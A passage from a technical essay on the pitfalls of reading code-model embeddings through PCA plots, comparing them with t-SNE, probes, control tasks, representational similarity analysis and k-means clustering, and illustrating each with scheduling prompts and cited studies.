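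Any baseline has to be hard enough to beat. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the metaphor paper for comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt. The test for a code model is equally easy if A and B only have to be closer to each other than to a request to sort a list, so the useful comparison is with C, the near-copy of A.

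### Checking clusters against an outside standard

Two studies compared how vectors were arranged with a measure of quality that didn't depend on the vectors. A team working on code gets that kind of measure by running the programs.

In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) transcribed each of 992 solutions from a thermodynamics exam in five ways and computed vectors with nine models. Solutions with similar vectors had only slightly more similar marks. In the best combination of transcription method and model, the rank correlation between the similarity of two solutions and the closeness of their marks was 0.198. They also clustered the solutions, choosing the number of clusters afterwards to make the marks within each cluster as uniform as possible. Even then, marks within a cluster typically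 spanned seven to nine points. PCA can't have caused this spread, because the clustering used the full vectors.

To find out why, they wrote a small crossed set of statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. Five were correct and worded differently. Each had three near-copies, each containing one of three errors, such as using degrees Celsius instead of absolute temperature. The statements' vectors clustered by wording, with each correct statement next to its flawed copies. Subtracting the mean (centring) made these clusters sharper. Centring is still the right choice, but the cleaner clusters it produces may reflect wording.

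In *EmbeddedKittens*, Fein and Fraser (2026) studied programs in Scratch, a language that children write by joining coloured blocks. For each of three classroom exercises, they measured the distance in vector space between each pupil's program and a reference solution, and compared it with the share of tests the program passed. With the best model for each exercise, distance accounted for 45%, 49% and 13% of the variation in test results. They suggest that the last figure is low because that exercise allows several different solutions, so a nearly correct program can be far from the reference solution.

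Their results also show that a cluster score can mislead when choosing between models. When they sorted projects into categories such as games and stories, the model with the tightest clusters had an F1 score of 0.44 at predicting the category, while one with looser clusters reached 0.56. The four-factor example shows how this can happen, because a category may be easy to read from a direction that contributes little to the distances between points.

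## How a PCA plot can mislead

A PCA plot can mislead in two opposite ways. Prompts with the same meaning may not group together in the plot even though the model uses their meaning, or the plot may show neat clusters even though the model does not track meaning. These two errors have different causes and require different checks.

### When the model uses meaning but the plot doesn't show it

The best evidence for the first mistake comes from the small network described earlier, which reported an easy and a hard feature perfectly although its leading principal components showed only the easy one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the network reads a list of binary inputs. The easy feature is the value of one of them. The hard feature is

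$$(W+X+Y+Z) \bmod 2,$$

which is 1 when an odd number of four other inputs are 1. Flipping any of the four flips the answer, so no single input gives a hint. The other inputs are noise. Each feature has its own output, so both matter equally to the task.

The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues add that the imbalance in variance, roughly ten to one, also appears in single units, since even those that carry information about the hard feature tend to respond more to the easy one.

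The hard feature lay along the third component. When the researchers trained networks on two, three or four easy features alongside it, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components, respectively. They also reduced one network's vectors to their leading components and computed its outputs from those. With two components, accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with at least four components.

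The network used this small share of the variance. For each feature, the researchers took the average difference between vectors with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Shifting the vectors along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answers for that feature without changing its answers for the easy one. Flipping the hard feature's answers also took a smaller shift than flipping the easy feature's.

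Learning order explains part of the imbalance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Another part arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can check whether exactly one of two inputs is on by testing for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods need different intermediate results, which spread the variance over several directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of it, the gap disappeared. Frequency also matters, since a feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

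The researchers also trained encoder-decoder transformers to take strings of letters and output eight features, such as whether a stretch of the string matched a given pattern. No feature explained much of the variance in the final encoder layer, but features that involved more letters generally explained more, and complex features explained less. In the decoder, simple features again explained more variance than complex ones, and features that came earlier in the output explained more than later ones.

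In another experiment, transformers were given English sentences from an artificial grammar and had to output properties such as tense and which noun was the subject. Sentence structure explained the most variance in the encoder, while noun identity explained the most in the decoder. PCA plots of a model's encoder and decoder can therefore emphasise different properties of the same input.

The bias towards easy features has exceptions. In ResNets, a family of image models, shape accounted for more variance than colour in some tasks, although the models learned colour first. In small feed-forward networks, dropout (switching off random units during training) removed or reversed the bias with several common optimisers, but only late in training. Transformers trained on the letter strings remained biased even with dropout.

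### Why wording may be the easy feature

The claim that wording is the easy feature in a code model is still only an inference, but two properties of the prompts support it.

A wording style affects most of a prompt's tokens, and a few words such as "Our workshop has" are enough to identify it. A precedence rule takes up only a few tokens, and the encoders above gave less variance to features that involved fewer tokens. The rule is also harder to compute. Let $u=1$ if the prompt uses "after" instead of "before", and let $v=1$ if it names job 4 first. Job 2 must start first exactly when

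$$(u+v)\bmod 2=0.$$

Swapping the job numbers in half of the prompts stops the word "before" from revealing the answer, but it also makes the meaning a sum modulo 2, which is a two-input version of the hard feature. Good prompt design may therefore keep the meaning from showing up in a PCA plot.

The comparison with the small networks may not hold, because they had to output both features, whereas a code generator has to get the meaning right but never has to output the wording. Training on varied paraphrases, unlike training on a single template, may therefore teach it to discard much of the wording.

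### Finding meaning that the plot leaves out

The main sign that a PCA plot is misleading is a mismatch between the plot and the programs the model writes. If prompts A and C overlap on the plot but the model reliably writes "<" for one and ">" for the other, the difference must be somewhere in its vectors. The instruction suffixes in the scheduling study may be a case of this. Scoring the later components and the full space, as in the four-factor example, can show where the difference lies.

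With a crossed prompt set, the analyst can also subtract each wording style's average vector from the embeddings of all prompts in that style, then run PCA again. This removes the average effect of wording and leaves the differences between the meanings' averages unchanged. In the earlier example with wording at ±3 and meaning at ±1, only the meaning axis remains, so it becomes the first component. The new plot can show that meaning is present in the embeddings, but it can't show that meaning dominates, because the analyst has removed the main competing source of variation.

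Keeping more components than a plot shows may be enough to preserve the distinction being tested. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' vectors distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information, using posts from Twitter and Reddit. One of their probes subtracts the average vector of the informational questions from that of the rhetorical ones, then scores each question by its dot product with the difference. They measured the probe's AUROC, the chance that a random rhetorical question scores higher than a random informational one. Reducing the vectors to 64 principal components changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point, across models and layers.

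This is good evidence that PCA needn't destroy the information a team is looking for, but that probe is unusually tolerant of lost components. Its score, apart from a constant, is

$$\sum_k \Delta_k t_k,$$

where $t_k$ is the question's position on component $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the two groups' averages there. On a component with little variance, both numbers are small, so the component barely affects the score even if it separates the groups cleanly. A trained classifier can give such a component a large weight, so it could lose more. Yao and colleagues made the comparison only for the averaging probe, and they didn't test two components. Still, the small networks lost the hard feature with two components and began to recover it with four, so much of the damage probably comes from stopping at two.

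A number of components that is enough for familiar prompts may be too small for new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket. They reduced the queries and keys in one attention layer to a few leading components, then ran the rest of the network as usual. With four components in place of the original 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

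Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models matched the originals more closely on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was small for spaces and keywords but larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. When they simplified one head to 16 components, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Scheduling programs also have to repeat names and job numbers accurately, so a team that chooses the number of components using some wording styles should check that choice on a held-out style.

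### Clusters from templates and sources

The second mistake is to attribute clusters to meaning when they have another cause, most commonly that the prompts come from different sources. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT, an encoder-only model, to compute vectors for 624,712 sentences from four collections. The collections contained Quora questions, sentences from novels and two selections of Wikipedia text. In a two-dimensional plot made with UMAP, a method described below, each collection formed its own cluster.

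Taking makespan prompts from one benchmark and tardiness prompts from another therefore carries the same risk as having different authors write them. The context around a request can have a similar effect. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) reports that prompts with different framings often occupied partly separate regions in PCA plots. In Mistral-7B, prompts framed as documentation were visibly separate from those with several other framings.

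To test whether the clusters reflect meaning or the prompt template, a team can reword the prompts in a new template without changing their meaning, then project the new embeddings onto the existing axes. If meaning produced the clusters, each new prompt should land near the original prompts with the same meaning. If the new prompts form their own cluster, the axes mostly reflect the template.

### Naming an axis after the prompts at its ends

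Reading the prompts with the highest and lowest scores can be an unreliable way to interpret a component. In the BERT study, the Quora sentences with the highest values on one coordinate of BERT's vectors were questions about the meanings of songs. The corresponding Wikipedia sentences described dated historical events, and those from the novels described people pulling documents or business cards out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one collection would have been confident in an interpretation that the other two didn't support.

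Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked pairs of annotators to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences with the highest values on a single coordinate, and in 82% of the sets chosen the same way along random directions in the vector space. The researchers explain that similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction have something in common. A principal component is also a direction, so a recognisable theme at one end doesn't show that the model uses that component to represent the theme.

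Principal components also change with the data. Yao and colleagues ran PCA separately on the Twitter and Reddit questions and compared each component with the one of the same rank in the other set. The average cosine similarity was close to zero at every layer. A statement such as "the first component represents the objective" therefore applies only to the prompt set analyzed, unless repeating the analysis on another set gives the same result.

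Researchers have since disagreed about what counts as an illusion. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned of illusions in methods that replace part of a model's vector and watch how the output changes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way the experiments trained and evaluated these methods. The objection doesn't affect the BERT finding that the coordinate's apparent meaning changed with the dataset, because that finding doesn't depend on this definition.

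### A few enormous values

In many language models, a few coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these massive activations typically occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. PCA ranks directions by variance, so these activations can dominate the first component.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of token vectors in the models' middle layers. Leaving out the first token cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Dropping the first token before averaging therefore isn't always enough to prevent this.

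A first component this large makes the explained variance misleading. Suppose the first component holds 97% of the variance and the second holds 1%. A caption giving the explained variance as 98% would be correct, but if the first component reflects only massive activations, the plot shows just a third of the remaining variance.

These figures describe single-token vectors. Averaging over a prompt dilutes the extreme values, but two prompts can still end up far apart if one has one more extreme token than the other. Wording can easily produce such a difference. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the coordinates that dominate similarity in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models correlate strongly with punctuation and with a token's position. Our example prompts differ in punctuation, since prompt A has two full stops and prompt B has three.

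When Timkey and van Schijndel left out the most dominant coordinate in BERT's second-to-last layer, the recomputed similarities accounted for only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, so distances on a plot may depend mostly on coordinates with modest influence on what the model writes.

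Not every model has this problem. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five together held about 19%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in layers with very large activations, while models without such activations needed hundreds of components to explain as much. Neither Delisle and Tan nor Timkey and van Schijndel tested CodeT5, so a team that uses it has to measure the effect itself.

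To test whether the first component reflects vector length, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) correlates each vector's length with its position on that component, then repeats PCA after scaling every vector to length one. A strong correlation suggests that the component does reflect length. For a prompt check, the scaling works best on the token vectors before averaging, because a single very long vector can otherwise determine the direction of the average.

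Another remedy is to leave out the extreme tokens. When Delisle and Tan dropped Qwen vectors more than five times the median length, they lost only about 0.8% of the vectors and almost eliminated the distortion in their measurements. Standardising every coordinate can also help. Timkey and van Schijndel found that similarities between words agreed better with human judgments after this step. These changes belong only in the copies of the vectors used for analysis, because massive activations help direct the model's attention and removing them from the running model can make it perform worse.

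### An offset that varies between prompts

Qwen2.5-Coder's vectors share a large common part. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found the same in older word vectors, where each word has one fixed vector. Subtracting the average vector and a few dominant directions improved results on tests of word similarity, categorisation and analogy.

Centring removes a constant offset, but not one whose strength varies. Write a prompt's vector as

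$$x_i=s_i c+r_i,$$

where $c$ is the shared direction, $s_i$ is its strength in prompt $i$ and $r_i$ is everything else. Centring leaves $(s_i-\bar s)c$, where $\bar s$ is the average strength. If the offset is large, even a small percentage change in $s_i$ can outweigh the differences in $r_i$.

In the last layer of XLNet, one of the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate differed by 5% between two wording styles, the styles would be 9 units apart, almost 12 times the standard deviation of the others. That difference alone could produce two neat clusters in a PCA plot.

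Subtracting each style's average embedding removes the average difference between styles. Deleting the leading components, as Mu and Viswanath did, is riskier because one of them may contain the meaning. Before deleting a component, a team should compute how much of its variance is explained by meaning.

### Too few prompts

A small prompt set can produce convincing patterns by chance. Suppose there are six prompts, three for each of two meanings, and a component orders them at random. Of the 20 ways to divide the six positions between the meanings, two put each meaning entirely on its own side, so the component has a 10% chance of separating the meanings perfectly. Six prompts allow five components, and an analyst who looks through all of them has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that does this.

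When the vectors have 1,024 coordinates and there are only a few dozen prompts, some direction will almost always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't search for that direction, but an analyst who tries several layers, pooling methods and pairs of components is searching for it manually.

People also readily see patterns in random samples. The two annotators in the BERT study looked at 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 14% of these sets, and only one did in another 38%.

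The permutation test described earlier corrects for chance if it includes every plot the analyst tried. The analyst can also leave out all the prompts for one meaning, run PCA again and compare the positions of the remaining prompts with those in the original plot. If the positions change a lot, the arrangement depended on a few prompts. One unusual prompt can determine a whole component, leaving the others bunched together in what looks like a cluster.

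### Gradients that turn into arches

Some properties, such as the number of jobs or the length of a prompt, vary gradually. PCA can turn one such property into a curve that looks like two separate properties.

Suppose ten prompts ask for schedules with 1 to 10 jobs, and the encoder's vectors have nine coordinates that switch on one after another. The first is 1 if there are at least two jobs, the second is 1 if there are at least three, and so on. Prompts with $k$ and $l$ jobs then differ in exactly $|k-l|$ coordinates. For this pattern, the scores of the prompt with $k$ jobs on the first two components are proportional to

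$$\cos\theta_k \quad\text{and}\quad \cos 2\theta_k,\qquad \theta_k=\frac{\pi(k-\tfrac12)}{10}.$$

Since $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, the second score is determined by the first, and the points lie on a parabola. The prompts with one job and with ten jobs have the same score on the second component, while those with five and six jobs are at the opposite extreme. The first component explains 62% of the variance and the second 16%, so the plot looks like a faithful summary, and an analyst might conclude that the model treats medium-sized problems as a special category. If the set contained only prompts with one, five and ten jobs, the points would form a triangle and look like three distinct types.

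*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a similar curve in plots of a model's vectors for prompts with different time horizons. At key positions, the first component explained 44% to 71% of the variance and the second 16% to 30%. The paper warns that its claim of curved geometry rests on two-dimensional projections, which can distort. The vectors may well follow a curved path, as in the jobs example, but a curve doesn't mean that the second component represents a second property.

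Colouring the points by the quantity that varies makes an arch easy to recognise. If the colours change steadily from one end to the other, the arch probably reflects only one gradient. Fitting the second component's scores as a quadratic function of the first's tests this numerically. If prompt length produces the arch, the prompts need rewriting to similar lengths before the plot can provide evidence about meaning.

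### Why t-SNE and UMAP don't solve the problem

Teams that distrust PCA often turn to t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods arrange the points in two dimensions so that close neighbours in the full space stay close. They can follow curved patterns and use information from many components, which a two-component PCA plot can't.

t-SNE can help with the first mistake. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that it can recover clusters that are well separated in the original data. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, t-SNE made the hard feature easier to see than the first two principal components did when there was only one easy feature. But with four easy features, the hard one was difficult to find without colouring the points by its value.

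Both methods start from distances between the same vectors. If wording, prompt length or a massive activation dominates those distances, it determines which points are neighbours. For instance, UMAP grouped the sentences in the BERT study by collection.

t-SNE can also introduce errors of its own. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the original points are nearly all the same distance apart but the plot shows two clear clusters. In another example, adding one badly placed point to data with two obvious clusters turns the plot into a shapeless blob. In a third, a plot with two tidy clusters misrepresents the third of the data that consists of outliers. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP reports an explained variance, so the reader has no simple measure of what the picture leaves out.

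A t-SNE plot can still suggest groups that PCA has missed. The team can then use the full vectors to count how often a prompt's nearest neighbour in another wording style has the same meaning. As a control, the team can run t-SNE with the same settings on random vectors of the same number and size, because any clusters in that plot come from the method.

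## Probes, similarity analysis, clustering and sparse features compared with PCA

A property that adds little to the distances between vectors can be missing from PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots. A probe uses labels to search for the property directly, even if it accounts for little of the variance. A probe can show that meaning is present in the vectors, but showing that meaning dominates them requires a method that measures distances or variance.

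### Training a probe on some wordings and testing it on others

The simplest probe for a property with two values is a linear classifier. It computes

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

for a prompt's vector $x$, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the labels. PCA would pick the direction with the most variance, whereas this training picks the direction that best separates the labels. In the four-factor example, a probe for meaning would put its weight on the fourth component, which the plot leaves out.

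For the scheduling prompts, the label could be whether the lower-numbered job starts first. The team trains the probe on the terse and workshop styles and tests it on the textbook style, so that the probe can't score well just by recognising a phrase from the training prompts.

Swapping the job numbers gives this test a baseline of exactly 50% accuracy on a balanced set. A classifier that uses only word counts must give the same answer for "Job 2 must start before job 4" and "Job 4 must start before job 2", so it gets one right and one wrong. A probe that does better on CodeT5's encoder vectors must be using word order. An encoder with random weights also mixes some word order into its vectors, so it is a good second baseline.

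Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, trained linear probes on the vectors of several older code models, including CodeT5. The probes recovered syntax and data flow well, but barely beat a simple baseline at recognising which algorithm a program implements.

The same experiments show that probe results can differ between the encoder and decoder. Using the best layer of each, probes for detecting misused variables had an error rate of 4.6% on CodeT5's encoder and 17.6% on its decoder. For recognising algorithms, the error rates were 22.8% and 26.8%. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that information is easier to extract from the encoder because its purpose is to supply the decoder with information. A failed probe on the decoder is therefore weak evidence that the model as a whole does not represent the program's meaning.

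### Control tasks

A powerful probe can reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

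$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the network did nearly as well on random tags, its high accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score on random tags to 80.6% and the score on real tags only to 97.2%. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help.

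Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

For the scheduling prompts, the equivalent control gives each problem a random label and keeps it in every wording. If the same problems appear in the training and test sets, a probe may match a reworded problem to the label it memorised in training. High accuracy on the random labels would reveal this. If the test problems are all new, no probe can predict their random labels better than chance, and good accuracy on the real labels is much more convincing. The strictest test therefore excludes one wording style and a set of problems from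 training, then scores the probe only on those problems in that style.

A different control checks whether the probe exploits some other property of the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for vectors from different positions in a model's written reasoning, because the outcome the probe predicts varies with position. It shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position and trains a control probe on them. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success. Shuffling labels within each wording style would provide the same check for prompts. This matters most when the set of prompts is incomplete, for example if nobody wrote workshop versions of the tardiness problems.

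*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural, because their fixed random tags make "love" always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the vectors contain no information about the random tags. Its probe scored 74.48% on them, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, although the paper's other tests had suggested that this probe was the most selective. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that a property is absent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it means that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited.

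### Probing what variables do

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) probed general-purpose language models for the role of a variable in a program, a property that depends on the code's behaviour. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates values, as a running total does, a "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far.

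The researchers wrote rules that detect eleven such roles and applied them to 126,926 files in five programming languages. They paired each variable that had a role with a similar variable in the same language that lacked it, which gave 4,238 test pairs. The vectors came from four layers of each of five language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.906 to 0.913, depending on the model.

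A classifier could achieve some of this success from the text alone. For most-wanted holders, one using only short character sequences from the code had an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes and 0.50 for guessing. Variable names mattered less, since replacing them with neutral ones lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

To test whether the probes tracked behaviour, the researchers collected 1,698 edits that removed a variable's role. The probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, and the text classifier did so 75% of the time. But when the probes had to answer yes or no, they still assigned the role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. So the probes' scores usually fell after an edit, but often not enough to change the answer.

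A new wording style could cause the same problem. Suppose a probe labels a prompt "job 2 first" when its score is above zero, and the textbook style raises every score by 4. The textbook versions of prompts A and C might then score 5 and 3, so the ranking is right but C gets the wrong label. If both meanings are equally common in the textbook style, the team can subtract the style's average score, leaving 1 and −1. The team should report accuracy before and after this correction, because only the uncorrected accuracy shows whether the original threshold works in the new style.

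Probe accuracy also depends on the position the vector is taken from. In one layer, the probes ranked originals above edits with 50% to 59% accuracy at the variable's own position, which is close to guessing, and 79% to 92% at the end of the statement. These models process code from left to right, and the code that determines a variable's role often comes after its name. In a decoder-only model, a probe for the precedence rule should likewise use a vector from after the whole rule, because the vector at "before" contains no information from the second job number.

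### Comparing distances between vectors with distances in meaning

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether prompts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It takes every pair of prompts, measures the distance between their vectors and the distance between their meanings, and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}=\rho\big(\{d(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\;\{m_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big),$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the distance in meaning and $\rho$ is usually a rank correlation. The method trains no classifier, and it can use degrees of difference. For example, $m_{ij}$ can come from the programs' outputs on a shared list of candidate schedules.

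An analyst can also compare the similarities between vectors with two idealised patterns. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) does this for models trained on toy languages, using one pattern in which similarity depends only on the inputs' hidden meaning and another in which it depends only on the correct output label. For the scheduling prompts, one pattern would depend only on meaning and the other only on wording style. The twelve prompts in the table form 66 pairs, of which 12 share a meaning and 18 share a style. Because each prompt appears in 11 pairs, the pairs aren't independent. The p-value should therefore come from shuffling the prompts' meaning labels within each style rather than from a standard correlation test.

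Like PCA, RSA gives the most weight to whatever causes the most variance. Take the earlier rectangle, with wording at ±3 and meaning at ±1, and put one prompt at each corner:

| Pair of prompts | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|
| Same wording, different meaning | 2 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 6 |
| Both different | 6.32 |

If $m_{ij}$ is 0 for pairs with the same meaning and 1 for pairs with different meanings, the distances have a rank correlation of exactly 0 with meaning and 0.87 with wording, even though the second coordinate identifies the meaning perfectly. Among only the pairs that differ in wording, the correlation with meaning rises to 1, because pairs with the same meaning are all 6 apart and pairs with different meanings are all 6.32 apart. The correlation over all pairs is evidence about which property dominates, and the correlation over the restricted pairs is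 evidence that meaning is present.

Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*, applied the method to CodeBERT, using programs that solve 255 problems in six programming languages. They measured meaning by the distances between the problem descriptions' vectors in BERT, a general text model. Before fine-tuning, CodeBERT's distances between programs matched these poorly in every layer and language. Even a little fine-tuning for code search, which involves matching descriptions to programs, clearly improved the match, mostly in the deeper layers, with a peak in the second-to-last.

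But the scores rose just as much for incorrect programs as for correct ones, although correct programs scored higher throughout. Naik and colleagues suspect that CodeBERT was learning surface patterns. Using BERT as the standard may also have contributed, because a failed attempt at a problem has the same topic as a correct solution, and BERT's vector for the description doesn't depend on whether the program works. This standard would also be useless for prompts A and C, since BERT may well give them nearly the same vector, a problem that distances computed from program outputs avoid.

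### Does fine-tuning add meaning or remove it?

Other work suggests that fine-tuning makes code representations worse. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) studied how pairs of tokens in a program are related, such as whether a keyword and a variable name belong to the same small piece of the syntax tree. Instead of training a classifier, they grouped the training pairs into clusters for each label and checked whether new pairs fell into the right ones.

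For CodeT5, this method correctly labelled 86% of the related pairs and 80% of the unrelated ones. For CodeRL, a larger CodeT5 model trained further on feedback from tests, the figures were 78% and 67%. Because the two models differ in both size and training, the drop can't be attributed to either alone, and results for data flow (which variable gets its value from which) don't consistently drop from CodeT5 to CodeRL. Anand and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuned models generally encode such relations worse than pretrained ones. The method also needed about twice as many clusters as labels, which suggests that the relations aren't encoded linearly and that a linear probe could miss some of them.

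Both findings can be true because they concern different properties. Naik and colleagues measured whether whole programs with similar descriptions have similar vectors, a property that training for code search directly rewards. Anand and colleagues measured detailed relations inside a program, which a model may not need for its new task.

*Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023) reports several properties of one model, UniXcoder, before and after training for code search:

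| What the probe predicts | Random vectors | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of each token | 76.14 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| Whether a syntax tree matches the code | 64.70 | 95.60 | 95.10 |
| Which programs solve the same problem | 46.10 | 73.25 | 71.55 |
| Complexity of the program's branching | 34.80 | 89.80 | 62.20 |

The third row is a retrieval score and the others are accuracies. Fine-tuning hardly affected the first three scores, but the probe became much worse at predicting how complicated the branching was. The paper suggests that this property is of little use for code search.

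The third row seems to contradict Naik and colleagues, because code-search training didn't improve the probe for shared meaning. Fine-tuning may have made information about meaning that was already present in the model more dominant, which would explain the difference. If fine-tuning stretches the meaning axis of the rectangle from ±1 to ±4 and leaves wording at ±3, a probe reads the meaning perfectly both before and after, while the RSA score for meaning rises from 0 to 0.87. This explanation is only an inference, because the two studies used different models and different measures of meaning.

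The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the training task. Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned PLBART, another encoder-decoder code model, for five tasks. The vectors lost the most information about the code after training to detect defects or duplicate programs, both classification tasks. They lost very little after training to translate between programming languages, and usually only slightly more after training to generate code from descriptions. Generating code from descriptions is the closest of these tasks to the scheduling model's, but Troshin and Chirkova still probed vectors for code. Anand and colleagues also tested only code as input, so neither study shows how fine-tuning affects the vectors of problem descriptions.

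Recent results outside code generation fit the idea that fine-tuning often reorganises information a model already has. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studies models trained to identify who does what to whom in a sentence. Training changed the deeper layers greatly, but probes had already found some of this information in the pretrained models, with F1 scores of 10% to 26%. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), fine-tuning made Qwen3-VL 8B better at answering questions about diagrams, although probes found largely the same information in it as before. The paper notes that the probes may have missed the changes.

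Fine-tuning changes the last layers most, so a team comparing checkpoints should include them. For UniXcoder, *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* also correlates the distances between programs before fine-tuning with those after it, for five tasks including code generation. The correlations were above 0.8 in the bottom nine of twelve layers, but at most 0.5 in the top layer for every task except code completion.

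### Clustering the vectors without a plot

A clustering algorithm can group the full vectors, which avoids the losses of a two-dimensional plot. The most common algorithm, k-means, starts with $K$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries to minimise

$$\sum_i\lVert x_i-c_{g(i)}\rVert^2,$$

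where $c_{g(i)}$ is the centre of the group that contains vector $i$. This is the numerator in the formula for $1-R^2$, so k-means is looking for the grouping that explains the most variance. In the rectangle, the best two groups are the two wording styles, which explain 90%. With four groups it finds the four corners, each with a single wording and a single meaning.

The algorithm needs no labels, but someone must choose $K$ and interpret the result. With the crossed scheduling prompts, a team can set $K$ to the number of wording styles and then to the number of meanings, and measure how well the clusters match each set of labels. If the clusters match meaning at both settings, that would be good evidence that meaning dominates. The embeddings could still encode meaning even if the clusters match wording.

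Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, used k-means to look for concepts that nobody had specified in advance. They took the vectors of individual tokens from 30,000 pieces of code and grouped them into 350 clusters, after removing very frequent tokens such as "int" and ";" that would have dominated the result. Three kinds of cluster emerged:

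- lexical, such as variable names ending in "1"
- syntactic, such as the comparison operators "<", "==" and "!="
- semantic, such as the mathematical functions "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow"

In pretrained CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a syntactic category, meaning that at least 90% of their tokens belonged to it. The number rose to 341 after fine-tuning to label syntax, but fell to 306 after fine-tuning to detect compilation errors and to 295 after fine-tuning to identify the programming language. This is further evidence that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the task.

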